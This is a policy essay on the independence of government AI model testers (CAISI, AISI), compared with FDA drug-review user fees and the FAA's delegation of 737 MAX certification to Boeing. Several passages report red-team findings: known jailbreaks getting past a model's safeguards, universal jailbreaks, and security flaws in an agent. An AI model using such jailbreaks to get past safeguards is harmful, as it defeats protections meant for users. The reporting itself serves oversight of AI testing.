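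The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. Attackers could learn what to try from detailed test questions, and a company may not want competitors to see its customers' names. But these reasons don't seem to justify withholding an entire seven-page framework. The government could black out the technical passages and still reveal who runs the tests, what a developer agrees to and whether anyone may publish the results. It says it cannot reasonably separate any part for release. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims.

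CAISI's role in the framework is also unclear. The government wrote the letter on behalf of the Treasury, two White House offices, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports. CAISI belongs to a different part of the Commerce Department. The secrecy dispute is therefore mainly about the White House's scheme. However, CAISI has stopped publishing its own results too, and members of Congress began asking why in August.

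The government hired a director for CAISI in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, the standards institute that oversees CAISI, now also runs the center, according to ABC News. A temporary head is in a weak position to resist White House requests, and staff who want to publish an awkward result have no permanent director to appeal to.

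### What outsiders would need to see

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not accept high-stakes AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith". Nor should the public accept official assurances about AI tests entirely on faith. To judge whether a government tester is independent, outsiders need to know its terms, methods and results.

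The terms of access determine what the tester is free to do. NIST did not say in its May announcement whether a developer may review a report before others see it, delay publication or end the testing early. These terms could matter more than who funds the tester, because a fully public tester that needs a company's permission to publish has less freedom than a fee-paid laboratory with a firm right to publish everything.

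The strength of a reassuring result depends on the test's methods. Suppose a model will help with a dangerous task in 1% of attempts. An evaluator who tries ten times has about a 10% chance of seeing this happen, while one who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance. If neither sees it, both could truthfully report "no success observed", but only the second has good evidence that the behaviour is rare. A tester under pressure could choose the smaller number, perhaps because time was short, without reporting anything false.

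In a hypothetical case where CAISI found serious problems in 10 of 40 evaluations but published only five favourable ones, each report could be accurate while the overall picture was badly misleading. CAISI has in fact carried out more than 40 evaluations, but that count does not indicate how often it found a fault or whether the developer fixed it.

CAISI could publish its standard agreement, the number of evaluations begun and finished, the time allowed for each, and the share in which it found a serious problem, while still protecting sensitive information. Cleared reviewers from another agency could examine a random sample of full reports, including classified ones. The TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across government, already gives CAISI feedback on its evaluations. This feedback helps guard against technical mistakes but offers less protection against political pressure,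 because the experts work for the same administration.

### Federal shares in AI companies

In June and July 2026, there was talk of the US federal government taking stakes in AI companies. OpenAI reportedly offered it a 5% stake in itself. Owning such stakes would give the government the shareholder's interest in test results described earlier.

If a company were worth, for illustration, $1 trillion, a 5% government stake in it would be worth $50 billion. If a damaging test report then lowered the share price by 1%, the government would lose $500 million on paper, which is 50 times CAISI's annual budget. Even if nobody ordered CAISI to soften the report, officials who negotiated the stake would have a reason to ask for more checks before publication, or to leave CAISI's budget small.

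The reported offer did not by itself give the government a financial interest in the company, because the Treasury loses nothing from a fall in the company's value until it owns the shares. During negotiations, the government could want the share price to be low if it is buying the shares, or high if it expects to receive them for free.

The US government made a deal of this kind in August 2025, when it agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, largely in exchange for grants it had promised but not yet paid. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, made the agreement. The conflict is remote because Intel does not build the kind of model that CAISI tests, but the case shows that the department is willing to own shares in an industry it oversees.

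If the government acquired part of a developer, it could put the shares in a fund that neither the Commerce Department nor the White House manages, and require CAISI to publish on a fixed timetable. This would separate the people who profit from those who test, but the government would still want its investment to do well, and a president who could direct both the fund and CAISI could still undo the separation.

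### The Genesis Mission pledges

Companies have also pledged $2.4 billion of tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission Consortium. The Genesis Mission is a federal programme to speed up science with AI. President Trump created it on 24 November 2025, and it brings 15 federal agencies together with companies, universities and the Energy Department's national laboratories, according to the government website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*.

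These pledges support research. A scientist might use the credits to design a battery material or analyse telescope data, and no company receives a safety report in return. The announced sum also overstates what the companies give up. A provider with idle machines can supply computing with a list price of $1 million at a much lower real cost, and may gain customers who keep using its service after the free credits run out.

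CAISI's reported budget comes from Congress. The Genesis pledges are for a different purpose, and there is no public sign that they fund CAISI's model tests. They could still influence the wider government, because the Energy Department would be reluctant to lose tools that its scientists use every day and could press for gentle treatment of the companies that supply them. This is a plausible worry about a dual mandate, but there is no evidence so far that it has affected a test.

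The draft Great American AI Act could make the separation less clear. Cybersecurity Dive reports that it would require NIST and the Energy Department to create testbeds for AI security with federal laboratories and private partners. These would be the closest American equivalent to the EU's co-funded facilities. If a developer supplied free computing to a testbed that later examined its model, it would be supporting its own tester. Congress could avoid this by requiring the testbeds to list every in-kind contribution and to test each company's models on another provider's machines.

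### Britain's institute and the Alignment Project

The British institute, AISI, has far more public money than CAISI. AISI has put its funding at £66 million a year, which roughly agrees with ABC News's description of CAISI's $10 million as about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and tests models with the developers' consent. Its larger budget lets it employ more specialists and build more of its own tests, so it depends less on developers for everything except the models.

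Companies help fund one of AISI's programmes, the Alignment Project, which supports research on making AI systems behave as people intend. AISI launched it in July 2025 with £15 million from a group of backers that included the Canadian government's AI safety institute, several philanthropies, Anthropic, and Amazon Web Services, which offered computing credits. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, when the British government said the fund totalled £27 million. OpenAI had pledged £5.6 million of that, or about a fifth. The first round of grants went to 60 projects in eight countries.

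AISI selects the outside researchers who receive the money. OpenAI said that its contribution gave it no influence over the selection and would pay for more of the projects that had already passed review. This is sensible, since a funder that cannot choose the projects has little opportunity to steer research away from its own weaknesses. However, the fund's named advisers include Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Advising on a research programme is different from awarding grants, and specialists in this field are scarce, but a published rule on when advisers must step aside would make the arrangement easier to trust.

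The Alignment Project does not appear to pay for AISI's tests of new models. If OpenAI withdrew, some academics would lose grants, but the testers would keep their public salaries. Even if all of OpenAI's £5.6 million counted as AISI income in a single year, it would be about 8% of the total, below the 10% and 15% benchmarks that Brundage and colleagues mention for audit clients. Those benchmarks are for audit fees, so they apply only loosely to a research gift.

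Company contributions could still affect testing indirectly. AISI's leaders can cite them as proof that the institute attracts partners, and may not want to embarrass a partner shortly before the next funding round. The people who run the research fund may also work near those who run the tests. AISI could limit this effect by keeping anyone who decides what a test report contains out of fundraising.

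### Safety and growth in the same agreements

The British government has combined safety work with its economic aims more openly in its agreements with three developers. These are memorandums of understanding, which set out intentions but are not legally binding.

The February 2025 agreement with Anthropic covers the use of its model Claude in public services and research with AISI on capabilities and security risks. Under an agreement made in July 2025, OpenAI would explore investment in British data centres and uses of AI across government, and would share technical information with AISI. In December 2025 Google DeepMind agreed to extend its safety research with AISI. Its plans also included an automated materials laboratory in Britain and early access to its scientific tools for British researchers.

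A minister with such an agreement has several reasons to value the developer. Suppose AISI finds a serious weakness in a model a week before the developer decides where to build a data centre. The official responsible for investment might ask AISI to delay warning the public. AISI's staff could refuse, but they and the official answer to the same department, and the minister would have to choose between a public warning and a possible investment.

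The agreements may also strengthen AISI. A developer might give a foreign institute less time with its models if it weren't promised government business and support for its investments. Britain has few other ways to secure access, since the largest American developers could decline to take part. But if the government negotiates commercial terms and testing together, a developer can ask for gentler treatment in one in return for generosity in the other. The government could reduce this risk by signing a separate testing agreement with fixed terms for access and publication, which would continue whether or not the company built anything in Britain.

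### Cooperation and unwelcome findings

Government testers defend close ties with developers on practical grounds. Developers know how a model was trained, which version they intend to release and which safeguards they have added. Without their help, a tester may spend weeks discovering something that an engineer could have explained in an hour, or may test a version that nobody will use. Expertise also comes from the same few companies. Geoffrey Irving, who became AISI's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barring everyone with such a background would make the testers more independent but probably less able to find faults.

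The published record supports this defence to some extent. In November 2024 the American and British institutes reported on their joint test of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In most of the American institute's tests, known methods got past the model's built-in safeguards, and it answered questions it should have refused. The institutes named Anthropic even though the company had given them access before release. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a program that uses websites on a person's behalf. An attacker could have combined them with another weakness to take control of the computer session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day and later described them publicly.

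AISI has also published broader findings that are unflattering to developers. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it reported finding "universal jailbreaks", methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested. It also reported progress. Finding a universal jailbreak took about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

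These examples show that cooperation has not stopped the institutes from finding and reporting faults. They are weaker evidence that the institutes would report the findings most damaging to a developer. OpenAI could describe the ChatGPT Agent flaws as a success because it had already repaired them. AISI has often withheld the names of the models it criticises. Its first published evaluations, in May 2024, identified five models only by colours and reported that all were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. Anonymity makes companies more willing to allow testing and still lets the public learn that the whole industry has a problem, but a hospital or bank cannot use anonymous results to avoid the worst model.

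The institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024 but published their report on 19 November, four weeks after customers had begun using it. A critical report at that stage can inform users and embarrass a developer, but it is a much smaller threat than a report that could delay a launch. The public record contains few cases that show how either institute would behave when a launch was at stake.

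## Drug review paid for by drug companies

American officials sometimes compare AI testing to drug approval. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an executive order for AI models that could create security vulnerabilities. Developers would release these models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". According to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026), officials were reacting to Mythos, an Anthropic model that could quickly find and exploit decades-old flaws in widely used software.

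The order that President Trump signed in June was much milder. It asks developers for up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release, according to Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026). PYMNTS (2026) reports in *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* that the outgoing White House AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, ruled out formal licensing in July. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has far more power over drugs. A company may not sell a new medicine in the United States until the FDA approves it, and the company must run and pay for the trials that show it is safe and effective.

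Drug companies also pay for most of the FDA's review of those trials. Congress introduced these fees in 1992, so researchers have had time to study how they affect the agency's decisions.

### The bargain of 1992

Before 1992, taxpayers funded drug review, and it was slow. A 1962 law gave the FDA 180 days to decide on an application, but the agency had too few reviewers and routinely missed the limit. When Congress changed the funding in 1992, the average review took more than 29 months, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), and 70% of new medicines won approval in another country first. Patients with AIDS and other fatal diseases had protested against the delays, and drug companies disliked them too, partly because their patents were running out while they waited.

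Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, companies pay fees that the FDA uses to hire reviewers, and the agency promises to decide within set times. The first goals were 12 months for a standard application and six for a "priority" drug, one that might greatly improve on existing treatments. The standard goal fell to 10 months after Congress revised the act in 1997, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). The FDA aims to meet these goals for 90% of new drugs. Since 2012, the review period for most new drugs has started after a 60-day initial check, so companies now wait about 12 months for a standard decision and eight for a priority one.

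The FDA can meet a deadline by refusing a drug and sending the company a "complete response letter", which lists the problems to fix before reapplying. The act therefore rewards fast decisions without formally rewarding approvals. A reviewer with doubts may still find approval easier, because a refusal brings complaints from the company and perhaps from patients, and then a second review of the same drug.

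### Who pays and how much

Congress sets a formula for the total the FDA should collect from drug companies each year, and the agency divides that total among them. According to FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, 80% is meant to come from annual fees on approved drugs and 20% from fees on new applications. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, a company pays $4,600,753 for an application with clinical data and $416,857 a year for each approved product, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug and device regulation.

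Many applicants pay nothing. Certain drugs for rare diseases are exempt from the fee, and a small business can get a waiver for its first application. In fiscal 2025 the FDA received the equivalent of 68 full applications with a fee and about 51 without one.

Fees covered 7% of the cost of this review work in fiscal 1993, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). By fiscal 2025 they covered 77%, or $1.36 billion of $1.76 billion. The share is slightly lower for the FDA's whole human drugs programme, which also covers generic drugs and other work. The table uses budget figures from the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026).

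| FDA human drugs programme | 2021 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public money | $689 million | $724 million | $685 million | $632 million |
| Fees | $1,308 million | $1,704 million | $1,813 million | $1,905 million |
| Share from fees | 65% | 70% | 73% | 75% |

The administration's 2027 request would cut public money for the programme by about 8% and raise fees by about 5%. Fees already supply just over half of the whole agency's budget, which is a record. National Law Review's *FDA’s Budget Proposals Seek to Increase User Fees, Advance MAHA Agenda* (2026) attributes this record to a deliberate shift in funding from taxpayers to industry. In testimony to Congress, the Personalized Medicine Coalition (2026), a group of nearly 200 health care institutions, asked that any increase come from public money.

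Congress tried to stop fees from replacing public funding. The FDA may spend the fees only if it also spends a minimum of public money on drug review, equal to what it spent in 1997 plus inflation. In fiscal 2025 the minimum was $288 million, and the agency spent $399 million of public money. If it had spent only the minimum and fees had made up the difference, fees would have covered 84% of drug review spending. The rule therefore guarantees some public money but does little to limit the agency's dependence on industry.

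Funding drug review through company fees can also draw public money away from other work. The FDA asked for $41.6 million in its 2027 budget to keep its spending above the minimums set by its fee programmes, because falling short would restrict its use of the fees.

### Why a refusal costs the FDA so little

The FDA loses little fee revenue by refusing a drug, whereas a testing laboratory that angers a client may lose that client's fees for years. The FDA keeps the application fee and forgoes an annual product fee of $416,857, about 0.03% of the $1.46 billion it collected in fiscal 2025. The loss is temporary because the agency sets the next year's fees by dividing its revenue target among the remaining products.

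The company also cannot seek approval from another regulator if it wants to sell the drug to Americans, so it must return to the FDA with better evidence. The FDA pools its fees, which it describes as "not a fee for service", so no review team depends on the money from the application it is reviewing.

This is close to the pooled payment described earlier, except that the FDA does the work itself. But the FDA still needs the industry as a whole to keep paying, and its authority to charge fees expires every five years.

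### Renegotiating every five years

Before each renewal, FDA officials and industry representatives negotiate the agency's performance goals for the next five years. They set out the goals in a "commitment letter", which the health secretary sends to Congress. Patient and consumer groups can comment. Congress can change the terms, but according to the Congressional Research Service, it has generally accepted them unchanged.

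The latest negotiations show how much companies can influence the terms. The FDA proposed a $10 million penalty for companies that run a drug's first human trial abroad. By April 2026 this had become a $2 million fee cut for companies that run the trial in the United States, as BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) reports. The dispute was about industrial policy more than safety, but a regulator that needs a deal could make similar concessions on safety.

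Consumer groups have a weaker position because they have no fees to offer in return for changes to the agreement. The FDA (2026) gave them an overview of the proposed agreement on 20 April, at the sixth consultation meeting. They raised concerns about transparency and about independent researchers' access to data.

Industry also uses the renewal to press for fewer refusals. The Chamber of Commerce argues that the FDA sends too many complete response letters for drugs it eventually approves, and supports an outside assessment of how the agency handles first reviews. A safety regulator should be wary of a request to refuse less often, but the Chamber blames many of these refusals on problems at factories. The proposed agreement adds two meetings where companies and the FDA could deal with those problems earlier, which would help patients as well as the companies.

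The FDA published the proposed commitment letter for fiscal years 2028 to 2032 on 14 August 2026 and took comments until 16 October. The letter keeps the current goals for reviewing applications, according to RAPS's *PDUFA VIII*. It would also let the FDA extend a deadline once at its own discretion, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), which could help a reviewer who finds a worrying result in the last week before a deadline. The health secretary must send the agreement to Congress by 15 January 2027, and the current law expires on 30 September that year. After the midterm elections in November, a senior FDA official said the results were unlikely to affect the renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*.

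BIO (2026), the main biotechnology trade group, warns that the FDA will lose its authority to collect the fees if Congress misses the September deadline. At the end of fiscal 2025, the agency had enough fee money in reserve to last about 11 and a half weeks. In 2022, Congress did not renew the act until late September. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Collects 'Majority' Of PDUFA Program Fees After Payment Plea* reports that the FDA then pleaded with companies to pay as soon as possible and drew on its reserves in the meantime. Pleading with companies it regulates was awkward for the agency, although the law required them to pay.

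A lapse would also hurt the industry, because its applications would stall. For that reason, a long lapse is unlikely, and the Chamber wants Congress to act well before the deadline. But a large company could still sell its drugs already on the market, while the FDA could lose most of its money for drug review. The agency's leaders therefore have a strong reason to reach an agreement that the industry will support.

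### Whether faster review made drugs less safe

Critics of the act worried that reviewers would miss dangers if they had to work faster. The simplest check is to count the drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. In *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002), Congress's audit office compared drugs with new active ingredients approved in the eight years before the fees began with those approved in the eight years after. Companies had withdrawn 6 of the 193 earlier drugs (3.1%) and 9 of the 259 later ones (3.5%).

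These numbers are too small to settle the question. One more withdrawal among the earlier drugs would have made their withdrawal rate the higher one. The result also depends on which years are counted. Companies had withdrawn 2 of the 128 drugs approved from 1993 to 1996, and 7 of the 131 approved from 1997 to 2000. Someone might conclude from the earlier years alone that fees had made drugs safer, or from the later years alone that the shorter deadlines of 1997 had done serious harm.

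*Industry Funding of the FDA* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2005) compared drugs from before and after the act. It found that the act had sped up approvals, but it found no statistically significant change in the rate of safety withdrawals. This is some evidence against a large increase in dangerous approvals, but it cannot rule out a moderate one. If 3% of drugs normally had to be withdrawn, researchers would need about 750 drugs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 6%. At the 1990s pace, 750 drugs is about 23 years of approvals.

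Most harmful drugs stay on the market. Doctors may learn not to give them to certain patients or at certain doses, and the FDA may add a warning to the label. In *The Risk We Bear*, Olson (2008) therefore looked at reports of serious adverse reactions, including those that led to hospitalisation or death. Drugs that were reviewed faster tended to have more of these reports, even after Olson allowed for other differences between drugs.

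Adverse reactions are much more common than withdrawals, so they can reveal smaller differences in safety. But doctors and patients report only some of them, and may be more likely to report problems with a new drug that has been in the news. The FDA also reviews drugs for serious illnesses faster, and patients who take those drugs are more likely to end up in hospital anyway. Statistical adjustments can reduce these problems but probably can't remove them.

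In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn studied when the FDA approved new drugs from 1950 onwards. They found that after review deadlines were introduced, approvals bunched in the weeks just before them. They then compared the later safety records of drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with those of drugs approved at other times.

Describing the original results, Carpenter told Outsourcing-Pharma (*FDA deadlines compromise drug safety*, 2008) that drugs approved just before the deadline were two to three times as likely to leave the market over safety concerns. They were also two to seven times as likely to receive a new "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. The estimates were very imprecise because withdrawals are rare. The paper's 95% confidence interval for the odds of a safety withdrawal ran from 1.3 to nearly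 28 times those of other drugs.

The FDA disputed the findings. Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported at the time that the agency was preparing a rebuttal, and FDA staff argued in the journal that had published the study that the researchers had misclassified some drugs. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledged errors in their data and published corrected estimates, which replace the original ratios as estimates of the risk, but they stood by their main conclusion. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a 2012 analysis by Carpenter with different co-authors, again linked approvals just before a deadline to later safety problems.

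Difficult cases might explain part of the pattern. Reviewers can approve a clearly safe drug early and may need all the available time for a doubtful one, so drugs approved near the deadline could be riskier even if nobody rushed. But if difficulty were the whole explanation, drugs approved after the deadline should be at least as risky, since they took even longer. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress More Likely To* reports that last-minute approvals had more problems than drugs that got more time and scrutiny. This makes rushing a more plausible explanation but doesn't prove that it was the cause.

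### Lives gained and lost

A slow review can also kill people, if an effective drug reaches them too late. Judging the act as a whole requires comparing the patients it harmed with those it helped. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) attempted this in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*. They estimated how much patients and companies gained from having drugs on the market earlier, and converted the total into years of life.

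They estimated that faster access saved at most about 310,000 life-years. Their extreme upper limit for the loss from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons was about 56,000 life-years. Even their lowest estimate of the gain was more than twice that limit.

Philipson and colleagues calculated the gain in life-years by dividing an economic benefit in dollars, which included company profits, by a value of about $100,000 per year of life. A profitable drug that relieved a minor complaint would therefore add "life-years" to the total without saving anyone. The upper limit on the loss also leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market, which was the main subject of Olson's study.

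The result still makes it hard to argue that the act did more harm than good. For that to be true, the uncounted harm would have to be very large or the estimate of the benefit badly wrong. But the deadline could be harmful even if the act was good overall. If it leads some reviewers to approve doubtful drugs in the last week, the FDA could give them more time in those cases and keep most of the benefit of faster review.

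### Deadlines or money

The 1992 act introduced fees, more staff and new deadlines together, so researchers who compare drugs approved before and after it are measuring the combined effect of all three. A rise in adverse reactions could come from rushed reviewers, even if they had no wish to please the industry.

Carpenter and colleagues' study comes closer to isolating the effect of the deadlines. The FDA was already collecting fees when it reviewed every drug in the safety comparison, so the source of its money cannot by itself explain why drugs approved near a deadline had worse safety records. A taxpayer-funded agency with the same deadlines and staff might have made the same mistakes.

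In *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003), Carpenter and other co-authors examined whether the source of funding for FDA staff affected the speed of review. They concluded that having more staff mattered most, whoever paid for them. In the 2008 paper, as quoted in Psychiatric Times, Carpenter's team recommended "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines", which they expected to keep reviews equally efficient without the additional safety risk.

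The deadlines are still connected to the industry's money, because companies agreed to pay fees in return for them and take part in renegotiating them. If a deadline causes a bad approval, the need for fees contributed to it indirectly. But Congress could break this connection and keep the fees by setting the review times itself.

Early limits on how the FDA could use the fees may also have mattered. At first the agency could spend them only on reviewing applications, so it could hire more reviewers but could not use the money to watch for problems after approval. Congress later allowed it to spend fees on that monitoring too.

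Governments can also push for faster reviews for their own reasons, and full public funding would not remove this pressure. The FDA now has a pilot programme that promises a decision within months to companies that agree to make their drugs more affordable, manufacture in the United States or address an unmet health need. In 2025 it gave vouchers for these faster reviews to 18 products. Lower prices and domestic factories may be worthwhile, but they don't make a drug easier to review safely.

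None of these studies directly measures whether dependence on fees makes FDA reviewers more lenient. To measure that, researchers would need to compare reviewers who had similar drugs, workloads and deadlines but different sources of funding. Comparing companies that paid with those that were exempt would not help much, because the fees are pooled and reviewers have no more financial reason to favour a company that paid than one that didn't. Many of the exempt drugs also treat rare diseases, for which the FDA often accepts smaller trials.

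### Choosing a regulator in Europe

European regulators often depend even more on fees. *From FDA to MHRA* (Demasi, 2022), an investigation for the medical journal BMJ, compared the share of six regulators' budgets that came from industry. It was 96% in Australia, 89% at the European Medicines Agency, 86% in Britain, 85% in Japan, 65% at the FDA and about half in Canada. The FDA figure matches the share for its human drugs programme in 2021, which had risen to 73% by 2026.

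The share of a regulator's budget that comes from drug companies does not by itself show how much influence they have, though a high share is a reason to look more closely. A regulator funded entirely by compulsory fees may be freer to refuse a drug than one that gets a third of its money from companies that can take their applications elsewhere. In the EU, companies can sometimes choose which national regulator leads the review.

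A company must apply to the European Medicines Agency for approval to sell certain medicines, including new cancer drugs and most biotechnology products. The agency's scientific committee appoints the national experts who lead the assessment, so the company cannot pick a lenient country. For many other medicines, including many generics, a company can apply in several countries at once and choose one as the "reference member state". That country's regulator writes the main assessment, and the others decide whether to accept it.

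National regulators earn fees for leading these reviews, which gives them a reason to attract applicants. A regulator could do so by being efficient or having good specialists, which would benefit patients, or by asking fewer difficult questions. In *Regulating Medicines in Europe* (2000), a study based partly on interviews with regulators and companies, Abraham and Lewis argued that national agencies competed for this work and that the competition pressured them to review faster.

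The other countries provide a check on a lenient lead country. Any of them can object if it sees a potential serious risk to public health, and an unresolved objection goes to a European committee. But their regulators have less time with the evidence than the lead country's, and they may want its cooperation when their own turn comes to lead. A lenient review also poses less risk for a generic copy of a medicine that patients have taken for decades than for a new drug.

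On this measure, the FDA's system is safer than its fee share suggests because, although it depends heavily on the industry, individual companies cannot punish it by leaving. A European regulator that leads many reviews could lose business as companies take individual applications elsewhere, much like a private laboratory. There appears to be no good study of whether companies that choose their lead regulator get more lenient decisions, so the difference in incentives is clearer than any difference in results.

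### Fees or full public funding

Some critics want taxpayers to pay for all drug review. BioCentury's *The case for scrapping user fees* (2025) argues that fees began as a temporary fix for a backlog and became permanent, and that Congress would fund the work itself "in a better world". Replacing the $1.36 billion that the FDA spent from drug review fees in fiscal 2025 would cost each American only about $4 a year. Companies would no longer negotiate a funding agreement, and the FDA could give patients, doctors and companies a more equal say in its review times.

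The main objection to ending the fees is that Congress might not replace the money. Between fiscal 2021 and 2026, the FDA's public funding rose from $3.29 billion to $3.43 billion, about 4% and well below inflation, while its income from fees rose by about 32%. If Congress replaced only part of the fees, the FDA would have to dismiss reviewers. The old delays could then return, or the remaining staff could face the same deadlines with less time for each drug, which would be worse for safety than the present system.

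Supporters of the fees can point to the staff they help fund. In fiscal 2025, fees and public funds together paid for the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff on drug review. The Chamber says that about 70% of new medicines now win approval in the United States first, and it credits the act for the change. The Chamber has an interest in saying so. Cheaper computing and better-prepared applications probably helped too, but the FDA could hardly have sped up so much without more reviewers.

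Congress could also keep the fees and remove the five-yearly negotiation, as it already does for tobacco. Tobacco companies pay the entire cost of the FDA's tobacco programme, about $688 million in fiscal 2026, under a law that does not expire. They pay a larger share than drug companies do, but they have no renewal to bargain over. Drug companies would probably resist a similar law, since they would still pay but lose their influence over the deadlines.

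## Aircraft certification delegated to manufacturers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying in the United States, relies on aircraft manufacturers for staff. When it reviews a Boeing design, Boeing employees make many of the safety findings on its behalf. This creates a conflict of interest because the people who check the aircraft work for the company that wants to sell it. The FDA relies on drug companies for money, through review fees much larger than any Boeing pays, but its own staff decide whether a drug may go on sale.

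Delegation can also weaken the regulator's own expertise. Fees let the FDA hire more reviewers, but an agency that delegates its reviews needs fewer, and engineers who rarely examine designs may lose the ability to tell whether someone else has examined one properly.

### How the FAA delegates its work

A new aircraft model needs a type certificate, which approves its design. Each aircraft built to that design needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the design and is safe to fly. The FAA's *Delegated Organizations* explains that federal law allows the agency to delegate the examination, testing and inspection behind its certificates to qualified private people. The agency has delegated this work for more than 50 years.

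Since 2005 the main programme for companies has been Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). A manufacturer with this authorisation sets up a unit of its own employees to act for the FAA. The regulation, eCFR's *Organization Designation Authorization*, says the unit's work can cover engineering, manufacturing, operations, airworthiness or maintenance. A member of the unit might study test results for a new part and find that it meets federal rules, or inspect a finished aircraft and find it safe to fly.

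The FAA keeps the final decision on a design. According to *Organization Designation Authorization*, a guide by the law firm Adams and Reese, the agency must review the work of the manufacturer's unit and agree with it before issuing a type certificate. The FAA also issues the original certificate that allows a factory to produce the aircraft. It can make any individual finding itself, and it was supposed to keep the novel and safety-critical ones and delegate routine work.

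Under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the company pays the unit's members, who answer to the FAA only while doing the FAA's work. Before ODA, the FAA appointed designees individually, many of them already employed by manufacturers, and gave each one a contact at the agency. Under ODA, Boeing appointed and managed about 1,500 designees, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Designees now communicated with the FAA's specialists through Boeing managers and advisers. This spared the specialists many routine questions but gave worried designees fewer chances to speak to them.

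An engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that the earlier designees knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. Boeing paid the designees under both systems, which created a conflict of interest, but the FAA had more power to counter it under the earlier one.

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had only 45 employees, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign regulators. Just 24 were engineers, six of them senior. If each designee made one finding a week and each FAA engineer could re-examine ten, the office could check 16% of the findings, even if its engineers did nothing else. The review also warned that these engineers might lack the technical insight to judge Boeing's compliance because they had been too little involved in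 the work.

### MCAS and the two crashes

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilot.

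MCAS was supposed to act when the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two sensors to measure this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could set it off.

MCAS originally worked only at high speed, in conditions rare on passenger flights, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing's test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly at lower speeds when it was close to a stall, the point at which the wings lose lift. Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The software could also activate repeatedly.

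Boeing had already built a version of MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, with more safeguards for an Air Force refuelling tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the controls.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. A day earlier, another crew on the same aircraft had stopped MCAS by cutting electrical power to the stabiliser, with advice from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. The crew did not record this in the maintenance log, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

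Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after another false sensor reading. MCAS activated four times during the six-minute flight, and all 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after regulators in China, the EU and elsewhere had done so, and did not let it fly again until November 2020.

### What the FAA knew about MCAS

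In June 2013 a group of Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. They worried that calling it a new function could bring "greater certification and training impact", and decided to present it outside the company as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. One of the FAA's designees at Boeing agreed. Boeing later told the House committee that the group had decided to keep the name MCAS, but according to the meeting's records, the name was to be used only inside the company.

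As Boeing's employees had hoped, the description led FAA engineers not to focus on MCAS. The engineers understood it as a change to speed trim that would activate only in limited conditions. The joint review concluded that Boeing should have clearly presented MCAS to them as new.

FAA staff also gave up control of the documents that might have corrected this impression. The agency at first kept approval of the stabiliser system's safety assessment. Boeing submitted a revised version in November 2016, and in December the FAA accepted it and delegated the approval to Boeing's unit. In January 2017 the FAA rejected a second assessment, of the flight-control computer, because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version. It certified the MAX on 8 March.

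Delegation also increased across the whole project. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing, or about a third. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%.

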